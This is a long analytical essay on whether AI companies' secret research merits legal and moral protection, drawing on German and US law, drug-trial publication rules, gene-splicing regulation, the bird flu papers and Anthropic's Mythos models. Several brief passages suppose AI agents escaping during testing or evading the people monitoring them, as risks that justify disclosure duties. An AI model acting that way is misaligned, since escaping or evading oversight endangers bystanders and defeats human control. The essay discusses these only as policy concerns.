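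German courts don't extend research freedom to scientific misconduct either. Gärditz's examples of misconduct include researchers who deliberately ignore signs of risk to avoid delaying a product. If OpenAI executives put speed before warnings about poor monitoring, as House Democrats allege, the company could hardly claim German research freedom for that work.

### How strong is each right?

The parliament's research service places trade secrets under Article 12, which protects the freedom to do business. Legislators need less justification to limit that freedom than to limit research. A law that exposes trade secrets must be proportionate and have sufficient reasons of public interest, while a law that limits the methods or results of research must protect something else the constitution protects.

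Whether a German court treats a company's work as research or as business matters a lot for most objections, since a wish to help smaller competitors might justify a limit on business but not on research. It matters less for an objection about safety, because the Basic Law also protects life and physical integrity. Even if a company persuaded the court that its secret training run was protected research, the court would have to weigh that freedom against the lives of the people at risk. The objectors would still have to show that the danger is real and that the restriction is proportionate to it.

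In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a Hesse law that required university researchers to tell a university body about findings that could seriously endanger life or health if used irresponsibly. The court read the law narrowly but, as Gärditz recounts, held that scientists at a public university have no constitutional right to complete silence. It relied partly on the duties that come with working at a public university, which an AI company doesn't have. But people need the warning at least as much when the danger comes from a company.

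Gärditz, again citing Britz, accepts that a duty to publish interferes with the freedom of research, but that legislators may impose one to protect more important constitutional interests.

### The motorcycle measurements

In 2013 an administrative court in Braunschweig considered whether researchers could refuse to hand over their data. The dispute concerned a video system that police used to measure other vehicles' speed while following them. Measurements from a police motorcycle became unreliable when it leaned into a bend. A federal institute that tests and approves such equipment carried out a week of test rides in 2010.

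An accident analyst who worked as an expert witness asked the institute for the measurements. He believed that the system was also inaccurate on straight roads and that courts might be convicting drivers based on false readings. The institute refused because it was preparing a publication and feared that people would take partial results out of context. In 2012 it published an article in a police technology journal, but it still wouldn't release the data, about 100 million measurements.

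The court ruled for the institute. It held that researchers may decide whether, when and to whom they release their material, and that they keep this right after they publish, since they may want to use the data again. The judges gave this right more weight than the public's democratic interest in official information. They also considered it irrelevant that the measurements might expose an error in an approved device, or that the institute might have had a financial motive.

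This ruling may hurt outsiders who want a company's test results less than it seems to. The analyst relied on a freedom of information law, and the court found no basic right behind his request that could compete with the institute's freedom. Someone whose life is endangered by a secret AI system does have such a right. The court also did not consider a law that sends inspectors into laboratories, so researchers might be entitled to refuse a stranger who asks for their data and still have to show it to a safety inspector.

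The institute had also published its findings, so other experts could at least criticise its reasoning. Gärditz cites the judgment with approval when he argues that researchers shouldn't have to hand over unpublished methods and results to anyone who asks. However, the court showed no interest in the institute's motive, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a decision not to publish deserves protection only if the reasons are scientific. His view seems better on that point, since an institute with money at stake has a reason to hide the errors that the analyst was looking for.

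### The American right to speak

The American Constitution doesn't mention scientific research, so defenders of research usually rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. According to Weingart's summary, the law professor James Weinstein argued in 2009 that free speech covers the right to communicate research, but that the basis for a right to conduct it is uncertain.

People who think the First Amendment protects research as well as publication compare research to news-gathering. They argue that stopping scientists from doing research keeps them from announcing findings, just as stopping journalists from gathering news keeps them from reporting it. Weinstein replies that research may matter as much as news to people's own decisions, but lacks the essential connection to democracy. This seems too sweeping, because voters deciding on climate policy need climate research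 at least as much as they need news.

Even if the comparison with journalism succeeds, it does little to protect secret research. A journalist's claim to a right to gather news depends on her intention to report it. A company that plans to tell nobody about its training method can't say that the research is a step towards speech. The argument therefore supports something like the publicity condition, though probably one that requires only an intention to publish.

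The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so companies can use it to challenge laws that require disclosure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AB 2013 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build generative AI systems. xAI argued that California was compelling it to speak and taking its trade secrets without compensation.

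In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described the secrets it might lose too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling was only preliminary, but it illustrates that a company can't protect everything it knows by calling it a trade secret. It has to explain what is secret and how disclosure would harm it.

xAI's main arguments were about speech and property, and a company that had never done any research could have made the same ones. The law also applies only to systems that developers offer to the public, so it doesn't reveal anything about a model that a company keeps to itself. Unlike safety disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, it is concerned with training data and not with catastrophic risks.

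### Why the law doesn't settle the moral question

| Law | What it can free researchers from | Does it depend on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Controls on the results of federally funded research | Yes, researchers ordinarily publish such results |
| American export rules | Licences for sharing technology with foreigners | Yes, but an intention to publish is enough |
| The 2025 rule on weights | Licences for exporting weights | Partly, since it also exempted weaker secret models |
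| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | The Act's duties before release or use | No |
| EU data protection law | Some limits on using personal data | No, but the meaning of "scientific research" is in dispute |
| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | State interference with research | Disputed, and Gärditz excludes purely internal work |
| First Amendment | Limits on communicating research | It protects publication, and perhaps the research behind it |

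American officials made publication a condition mainly in rules about spreading knowledge, where it clearly matters. European legislators left it out of a rule about work in the laboratory, perhaps because they expected most of the danger to begin when someone released or used the system. That was reasonable for most software, but a model that escapes during testing can harm people before its owner releases it.

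None of these laws makes companies immune to safety objections. The exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act ends when a company releases a system, puts it into service or tests it in the real world. German judges must weigh freedom of research against life and health. The American export rules don't give anyone a right to run a dangerous experiment, whether or not they publish the results. A company could at most use these laws to show that a particular restriction doesn't apply to it, or that legislators need a better reason for the restriction.

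Legislators may also exempt research for reasons unrelated to whether it deserves special freedom, such as attracting investment, sparing small companies paperwork or avoiding rules that nobody can enforce. The control on secret weights took effect in January 2025, and four months later the government announced its end in a press release. The moral claims of AI companies probably did not change twice in those four months, so the changes in the law probably had other causes.

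A company that relies on Article 2(8) may be right that it can train its model without telling anyone. People who think the training endangers them can accept this and still ask legislators to change the article. If the company replies that the change would violate the freedom of research, it can't cite the exemption as support, because the dispute is about whether the exemption should exist.

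## When research put people at risk, was openness part of the bargain?

Private companies were doing research that could hurt people before AI companies existed. Drug companies test substances on volunteers before anyone knows whether the substances are safe. In the 1970s, companies began moving genes between species while many biologists feared the altered organisms would escape. People demanded openness in both fields, but they wanted to know very different things.

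### What researchers owe volunteers

Someone who joins a drug trial may get a drug that does nothing or makes her worse, and most of the benefit goes to future patients. In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), the bioethicists Emanuel, Wendler and Grady argued that her consent is never enough to justify the trial. The research must also be valuable, and they think a study has no value if nobody is likely to hear about its results. Researchers may expose volunteers to risk only if society learns something, so they have to share what they find, whether or not the drug worked. Otherwise they risk exploiting the volunteers.

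On this view, publication is part of what makes a trial permissible. Emanuel and colleagues don't require publication in a journal, so a company could post its results in a public database. But a company that keeps the results of a disappointing trial secret has put other people's health at risk without sharing the knowledge that was supposed to justify that risk.

The British researcher Iain Chalmers (1990) had already called the failure to publish a well-designed trial a form of scientific misconduct. He thought it was almost certainly more common than faking data and more likely to harm patients. Other researchers may catch faked data by trying to repeat the experiment, but they cannot check a trial they have never heard of.

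One of his examples comes from Harare, where in 1977 doctors who were short of hospital beds tested whether women expecting twins should routinely rest in hospital. A preliminary analysis suggested that this made premature birth more likely. The hospital dropped the practice, but the doctors didn't think it was their job to tell anyone else. Seven years later two visitors came across the data and helped to publish them, and obstetricians elsewhere began to reconsider a policy that many had accepted for four decades. The doctors had no product to protect, so commercial secrecy isn't the only reason that results go unpublished.

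Chalmers and his colleagues also asked more than 40,000 obstetricians and paediatricians about unpublished trials and heard of only 18. He was sure the survey had missed many, so he proposed that researchers register every trial at the start, before anyone knows the results.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international code of medical research ethics, now requires researchers to register a trial publicly before they recruit the first participant and to make the results public even if they are negative or inconclusive. Sponsors, including companies, have obligations too.

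In *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, Dickersin and Chalmers (2010) go further and call under-reporting misconduct "in any field of scientific enquiry", because it delays discovery. If they are right, AI companies routinely commit misconduct. But their argument concerns scientific progress, and a company can reply that it never promised to share its discoveries. The argument about volunteers is harder to dismiss because it concerns what researchers may do to people.

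### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much unpublished trials can distort what doctors believe. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it will rely on, say in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results, including raw data. The researchers used the FDA's files to compare what companies had submitted with what appeared in journals.

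They looked at 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had 12,564 patients in all.

| The FDA's judgement | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive anyway | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 were published and 23, with 3,449 patients, were not. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 48 positive results, or 94%. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials to be positive, or 51%.

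The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files. Every drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the articles exaggerated real effects.

The study doesn't show whether companies withheld poor results or journals rejected them. A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely unpublished. Many of the others appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and most of those articles didn't address the original question of whether the drug beat a placebo. A reader could therefore have found a trial without learning that it had failed, so the lower count of unpublished trials does little for the companies' reputation.

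The FDA knew about the failures all along and could use them to decide whether to approve a drug. But doctors choosing between a drug and another treatment relied on the journals, so telling the regulator did not inform them. It did create a complete record, which other researchers could later obtain and use to show how misleading the journals were.

### Did the new duties work?

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. In 2007 Congress required registration for many trials and provided for a public database of results. Companies must now report harmful events as well as the main outcomes, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

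Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the other 15 (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The new rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have embarrassed antidepressant makers into behaving better anyway.

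Many researchers still ignore the law. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them and were past the deadline. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). European researchers seem no better. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) puts their compliance with the legal deadline for posting results at 48%. A duty to publish needs enforcement, but Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that American officials had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

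The American rules also exempt Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people. Many of these volunteers are healthy and can't benefit from the drug. If the argument about exploitation is right, the law exempts the trials whose volunteers have the strongest claim to publication.

Even with these gaps, the duty to report trials is unusual because it doesn't depend on who pays for the research. Fernández Pinto (2020), in *Open Science for private Interests?*, complains that the open science movement mostly makes demands of publicly funded researchers, often because taxpayers shouldn't pay for the same work twice, and leaves companies free to be open when it suits them. The argument about taxpayers doesn't apply to an AI company that spends its own money, but drug companies also spend their own money and still have to report their trials because their research puts people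 at risk.

### Gene splicing and the city of Cambridge

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for resisting antibiotics or causing cancer, and then infect people outside the laboratory. This worry is much closer to the objection against AI companies, because the people at risk had no part in the research.

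In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required stricter containment for riskier work. Laboratories that took NIH money had to comply, and their institutions had to set up safety committees. Later revisions put outsiders on these committees and let the public see the minutes.

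Companies using their own money were free to ignore all this. Drug companies generally said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. But they disliked the restrictions on cultures of more than ten litres, which hindered production, and they wanted protection for proprietary information. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have bound private laboratories, but passed none of them.

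The NIH instead set up a procedure for companies that volunteered. A company could submit its plans and mark whatever it considered a trade secret. Before submitting them, it could lend the documents to the NIH and ask whether officials would have to make them public. The agency's advisers discussed companies' plans for large-scale production in closed sessions.

A company that followed the guidelines also needed its own safety committee with at least two outside members. But it could pay the outside members for serving, and the other members could review projects in which they had a financial interest, as long as they weren't working on them. These committees saw the details of the work but were hardly independent of the company.

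When Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked for advice from a panel of residents that included a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer. The panel concluded in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under conditions somewhat tougher than the NIH's. It also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council then passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the work.

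In 1981 the city adopted a fuller ordinance, after the gene-splicing company Biogen had shown interest in opening a laboratory there. Companies now needed a permit and had to convince the city's biohazards committee that their precautions were adequate. Several Massachusetts towns adopted similar rules. Some required community representatives on a company's safety committee to keep the company's trade secrets, unless they had to disclose them to deal with a public health hazard.

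| Laboratory | Were the safety rules binding? | Who could see how it controlled the risks? |
|---|---|---|
| University with NIH money | Yes | Its safety committee, the NIH and, through the minutes, the public |
| Company outside places like Cambridge | No | Its own committee, and the NIH if the company chose to submit its plans |
| Company in Cambridge | Yes | Its own committee and the city's |

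Cambridge asked companies which organisms they were using and how they would contain them, but didn't ask them to publish their discoveries. Openness didn't excuse anyone from the rules either. The city regulated Harvard's biologists even though they expected to publish their results, because publishing doesn't stop a bacterium from escaping.

Recombinant DNA turned out to be far safer than many people had feared, so the voluntary system for companies was never seriously tested, and its record is little evidence of how it would have coped with a real danger. Cambridge is better evidence of how inspection affects companies. Biogen came despite the city's rules, and Cambridge became one of the world's major centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but local inspection didn't drive them all away.

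### Are bystanders like volunteers?

Under research ethics, a company that runs a trial may not hide the results from everyone, even though the volunteers agreed to take part. People whose computers an escaped AI agent might attack haven't agreed to anything, so they seem to have an even stronger claim to know what the AI company has learned.

This is only partly right. A drug trial uses volunteers to gain knowledge, so its sponsor owes it to them to share that knowledge. An AI training run doesn't need the bystanders it puts at risk. Their complaint is that the company endangers them without permission, and publishing the results afterwards can't make up for that. If a company tested explosives beside a village, publishing the measurements in a physics journal wouldn't satisfy the villagers. They would want to know in advance how far the debris could fly, and they might want the tests to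 stop.

The lack of consent therefore strengthens the bystanders' claim to a warning and a say in the decision. It does less to support a duty to publish findings.

Some people are both users and research subjects. In 2012 Facebook altered the number of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. The results, published in 2014, caused an outcry because the users had not knowingly agreed to an experiment. Facebook would have escaped the criticism by keeping quiet, which gives companies a bad incentive. When an AI company tests whether a new chatbot version makes people lonelier or more dependent on it, the argument about volunteers applies almost unchanged, and the company should publish what it finds.

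Drugs and AI also differ in what people can do with the results. Doctors need trial results to choose treatments, so hiding a failed trial can harm patients. But a hospital's head of computing wouldn't be any safer for knowing which texts a company used to train its model, or in what order. A rival company could use that information to build another dangerous model.

However, companies also test whether their models can break into computers or evade the people monitoring them. These results are much more like trial results, because people outside the company can use them to decide what precautions to take. If a company reports only the tests that its safeguards passed, it can mislead outsiders, just as selective publication misled the doctors who read that 94% of antidepressant trials had succeeded.

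Chalmers's remedy would suit such tests well. A company could register a safety test before running it, state what would count as failure, and report the result whatever it was, without saying how it trained the model. AI companies run far more tests than drug companies run trials, and many of the tests are informal, so registering them all would be unworkable. But an AI company could register the tests it intends to cite as evidence that a model is safe, just as the FDA's rule covers the trials a company intends to use in support of an application.

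### Findings and hazards

The two precedents support different duties. A duty to publish requires researchers to make their methods and results available to anyone who could use them, usually once the work is finished. A duty to disclose hazards requires them to tell people at risk, or someone who can protect them, what might go wrong and what the researchers are doing about it. That duty begins as soon as researchers have good reason to suspect a danger, which may be long before they have a finding worth publishing.

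Resnik's *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication* describes three cases that help separate the duties. In 1995 the Boots Company hid a finding by making Betty Dong, a pharmacologist at a California university, withdraw a paper showing that its thyroid drug was no better than cheaper ones. The drug wasn't dangerous, but patients were wasting a lot of money on it.

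Nancy Olivieri, a doctor in Toronto, was testing a drug for the blood disease thalassaemia when she saw iron building up to dangerous levels in some patients' livers. She wanted to tell the hospital's ethics board so that patients could learn of the risk. Apotex, the drug's maker, tried to stop her. When she told the board anyway, Apotex ended the study and threatened to sue her if she warned patients or regulators. Even someone who thinks companies may keep all their findings secret should be appalled by how Apotex acted.

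In the third case, two scientists at the tobacco company Philip Morris in the 1980s found that nicotine was highly addictive, and looked for substances that would make cigarettes more addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper and closed their laboratory. Resnik thinks this case is fundamentally different because Philip Morris did the research in its own laboratory. He would forbid companies to suppress university research but let them protect trade secrets developed in their own laboratories, since they might otherwise do less research.

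His concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but he seems wrong to focus on where the research happened. Smokers needed to know that nicotine was addictive, whether a professor or a company employee had discovered it. Philip Morris could have disclosed the danger without revealing the formula for a more addictive cigarette, which the world was better off without.

Leaving a finding unpublished can itself put people at risk. In 1980 British doctors tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on patients who had suffered heart attacks. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on the placebo. The doctors put the difference down to chance. The maker abandoned the drug for commercial reasons, and the doctors didn't publish the trial until 1993. Nobody was in danger from lorcainide by then, but earlier publication could have warned other doctors, who had spent the 1980s prescribing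 similar drugs that also turned out to kill people.

An AI company's failures can matter in the same way. If it abandons a method of controlling models that a rival still relies on, the people exposed to the rival's model need someone to know that the method failed. A duty limited to the company's own products wouldn't cover that failure.

A duty to disclose hazards would require much less than publication for most of what AI companies keep secret. It would cover escapes, near misses, failed safeguards and warnings from staff, but rarely the full training method or the weights. Some hazards are dangerous to describe, as scientists found in the dispute over the 2011 bird flu papers, so a company might have to tell a safety agency before telling the public.

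People at risk have good reason to want to know when a company's training method is the source of the danger, for example when the company adopts a design that makes a model harder to monitor. They don't need instructions for building it, but an expert checking the company's account of the problem may well need to see the design.

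## What if publishing the research would itself be dangerous?

Suppose two companies each train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. One publishes the weights and a full account of its methods. The other keeps both secret because it fears people would misuse them. The publicity condition seems to give the special protection of research freedom to the reckless company and deny it to the careful one.

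Part of this objection is easy to answer. The reckless company gets only a presumption in its favour, which a legislature could overcome by pointing to the grave harm that publication makes likely. Anyone who accepts the publicity condition can also agree that some things should stay secret. But the careful company still loses the presumption by acting responsibly, and a company that wanted to keep it would have a reason to publish what it shouldn't. How much this matters depends on how much research is dangerous to publish.

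### Openness about what?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a company can be open about some things and closed about others. He expected almost any extra openness to do good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques. He had doubts about openness in the last stages of a race to build superintelligent AI.

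If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if five rivals are a month behind, waiting probably means losing the lead to whichever of them is least careful. A precaution that makes the system slower or less capable creates the same problem.

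| What a developer is open about | Benefits Bostrom expects | Harms he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful techniques spread faster, and a small group is less likely to keep all the benefits | A closer race, with less room to pause or accept a weaker but safer system |
| Safety techniques and risks | Outsiders can improve the techniques | Few, unless the company also reveals a lot about other things |
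| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Possibly a fiercer race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals trust one another more and feel less pressure to cut corners | Few |

Bostrom also mentions open data but doesn't assess it separately. Sharing data would presumably make the race closer too, since data is one of the things that would still separate developers with the same algorithms.

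He thinks developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because the feedback they get about what a system can do is more objective. If so, outside critics are especially useful for work on safety, where insiders may share the same blind spot.

This analysis gives secretive companies only limited support. People who feel endangered mostly want to know about risks, safeguards, capabilities and plans, and Bostrom sees considerable benefit in openness about all of them. His case for secrecy is strongest for code and methods, and even there it works only if the leading developer uses its lead to be careful. If a company hides its methods and then trains its next model as fast as it can, it gains a commercial advantage, but the public doesn't get the pause that was supposed to justify the secrecy.

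### When publication helps defenders

Bostrom was mostly worried about rival developers. OpenAI raised a different problem, misuse by criminals and hostile governments, in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible English. It held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Several researchers who published similar models argued, as computer security experts often do, that openness would help people defend themselves.

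Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the argument for disclosing software flaws carries over to AI. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. And learning how to enrich uranium doesn't help a country protect its cities from a nuclear bomb.

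The danger of publishing depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train it.

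Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. Companies can warn their staff, but people can't easily stop relying on a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases.

They don't weigh the other benefits of publication, such as holding laboratories to account. They also deal mainly with deliberate misuse. The fear that a company's AI agents will escape is a fear of a fault in the system, which outsiders who understand the system might help to fix. A company can't justify hiding its accident records just by citing the risk of criminal misuse.

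Open weights are the hardest case because once people have downloaded a model, the company can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security. It was still less capable in both than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and in biology it added little to what existing open models could do.

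This is a sensible test of what attackers gain, but if every developer releases a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total increase in danger can be large. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* that they had filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model showed little knowledge of the subject even after they trained it further on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm its other abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering may allow some companies to publish weights that would otherwise be too risky. It is less promising against hacking, which depends on general programming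 skill rather than on a few rare facts.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

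That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly. Fouchier's, for instance, made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Most members now thought the details wouldn't immediately help anyone do harm and might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable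 way to share the details only with approved scientists, partly because of American export rules. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce this result. He may have been right. But even without any pressure, well-informed people who had read everything disagreed about the danger, and many of them reversed their view within four months. A company that decides alone that its work is too dangerous to publish can make the same mistakes, and nobody outside the company votes on the decision.

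The board was also deciding after the viruses had been made, so withholding the papers could reduce the risk that someone would copy the viruses but not the risk that one would escape from the laboratory.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to make the model generally available, because attackers could also use it to find flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers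 found them.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the new Mythos 5 model that blocks risky requests or passes them to a weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited better guardrails for the release, and that this came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public.

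Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company limits access because people could misuse such a model to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

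Anthropic restricts unguarded use of the model. It also withheld the details of flaws that nobody had yet patched, and instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Robert Hooke used an anagram for the same purpose in 1676. Anthropic doesn't share the model's weights with anyone, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

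The danger of misuse is a good reason to restrict use of a model without safeguards, keep unpatched flaws secret and protect the weights, but a much weaker reason to hide the model's size.

Some security experts doubted that the restrictions achieved much. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the testers had told these models which code to look at and what to look for. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, none of the models tested found the flaw when given a whole file without hints. They found it reliably only after reading a precise description of how it worked.

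Fort's company and Semgrep both sell security products, so each has an interest in the answer, but their results are consistent with each other. Weaker models could recognise a flaw described to them but couldn't find it unaided, so Anthropic had good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws as well as the model.

The advantage didn't last long. By the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that other security tools already rivalled Mythos at finding serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

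Mythos also weakens the usual case for publishing software flaws, because that case depends on quick patches. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. If people find flaws much faster than they can fix them, publishing each one promptly would help attackers more than it used to.

But secrecy can also leave defenders exposed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies have begun to help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, but there may be nobody checking the software the hospital wrote itself. In August Anthropic partly addressed this concern. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that business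 customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code without getting direct access to the model.

### The dilemma

A company that publishes research like this may increase the danger that outsiders complain about. But if it keeps the research secret, the public gets neither the knowledge nor the chance to criticise it, and those benefits justified giving research special freedom.

A good reason for secrecy doesn't remove the second problem. Anthropic may be right to hide an unpatched flaw, but nobody outside the company can criticise what it has hidden. Similarly, a hospital may be right to keep its patients' records private, but it can't then expect the public to treat those records as proof that its surgeons are good.

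### Publish the risk but not the recipe

A company might escape the dilemma by publishing what it has learned about a danger without explaining how to cause it. Anthropic did this when it announced that Mythos had found flaws in every major browser but withheld the details until the flaws were fixed. Users learned to install updates quickly, without attackers learning much they could use. This works very well where a patch is possible, because the secrecy is temporary and critics can eventually check the claim.

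This approach works less well when nobody can fix the problem. The details of a dangerous virus might remain dangerous for decades, so critics would never see them. A finding published without details can also sometimes give people most of what they need to reproduce it, as Semgrep's experiment suggests for software. People can even learn what to try just from hearing that something is possible.

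The other difficulty is that critics often need the recipe to check the finding, just as they need the details of a safety test to judge its score. Approved experts might be able to see the recipe in private, if somebody can choose them well. But publishing only the finding gives the public a valuable warning but little chance to discover if the company is wrong.

The company also decides which details are too dangerous to publish. Its staff will probably be tempted to include embarrassing details among them, and an outsider who hasn't seen the details can't easily object.

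### Find another justification

Perhaps we should accept that work too dangerous to publish needs some justification other than the freedom of open inquiry. Leo Szilard could defend keeping nuclear results from Germany in 1940 by pointing to the war, so he didn't need a theory of academic freedom.

Anthropic has a decent argument of this kind for Mythos. When its partners repair a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer without having to read any research. That benefit is a reason to let the work continue under suitable precautions, and people can weigh it against the risk as they would for a vaccine factory.

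After the bird flu dispute, American officials began to consider whether risky experiments were worth doing, as well as what scientists should publish. In October 2014, they paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. When they lifted the pause in December 2017, they required a review of the expected risks and benefits before such work could be funded.

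This answer seems right in principle, but companies would still have a reason to publish too much. Legislators can reduce the problem by treating a dangerous publication as a harm in itself. But then they have to judge which publications are dangerous, and the bird flu board's experience shows how hard that is.

The other justification may also depend on secret information. People can see benefits such as patches, but often can't see the risks they must weigh against them. When the justification is national security, the government may hide its reasons too. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to shut both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. It accepts that the government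 should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

That complaint is fair, and people who live with the risks of secret research can make the same one about a company that tells them its work is safe but won't say how it knows.

### Would the company keep the secret without competitors?

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and they can cite safety to hide them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would still withhold the same information if it had no competitors.

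If OpenAI and Google didn't exist, Anthropic would surely still hide unpatched flaws, because criminals could exploit them. It would probably still restrict unguarded use of Mythos. It seems less likely that it would hide the model's size. Applying the test to one secret at a time is much more useful than asking whether Anthropic is sincere in general.

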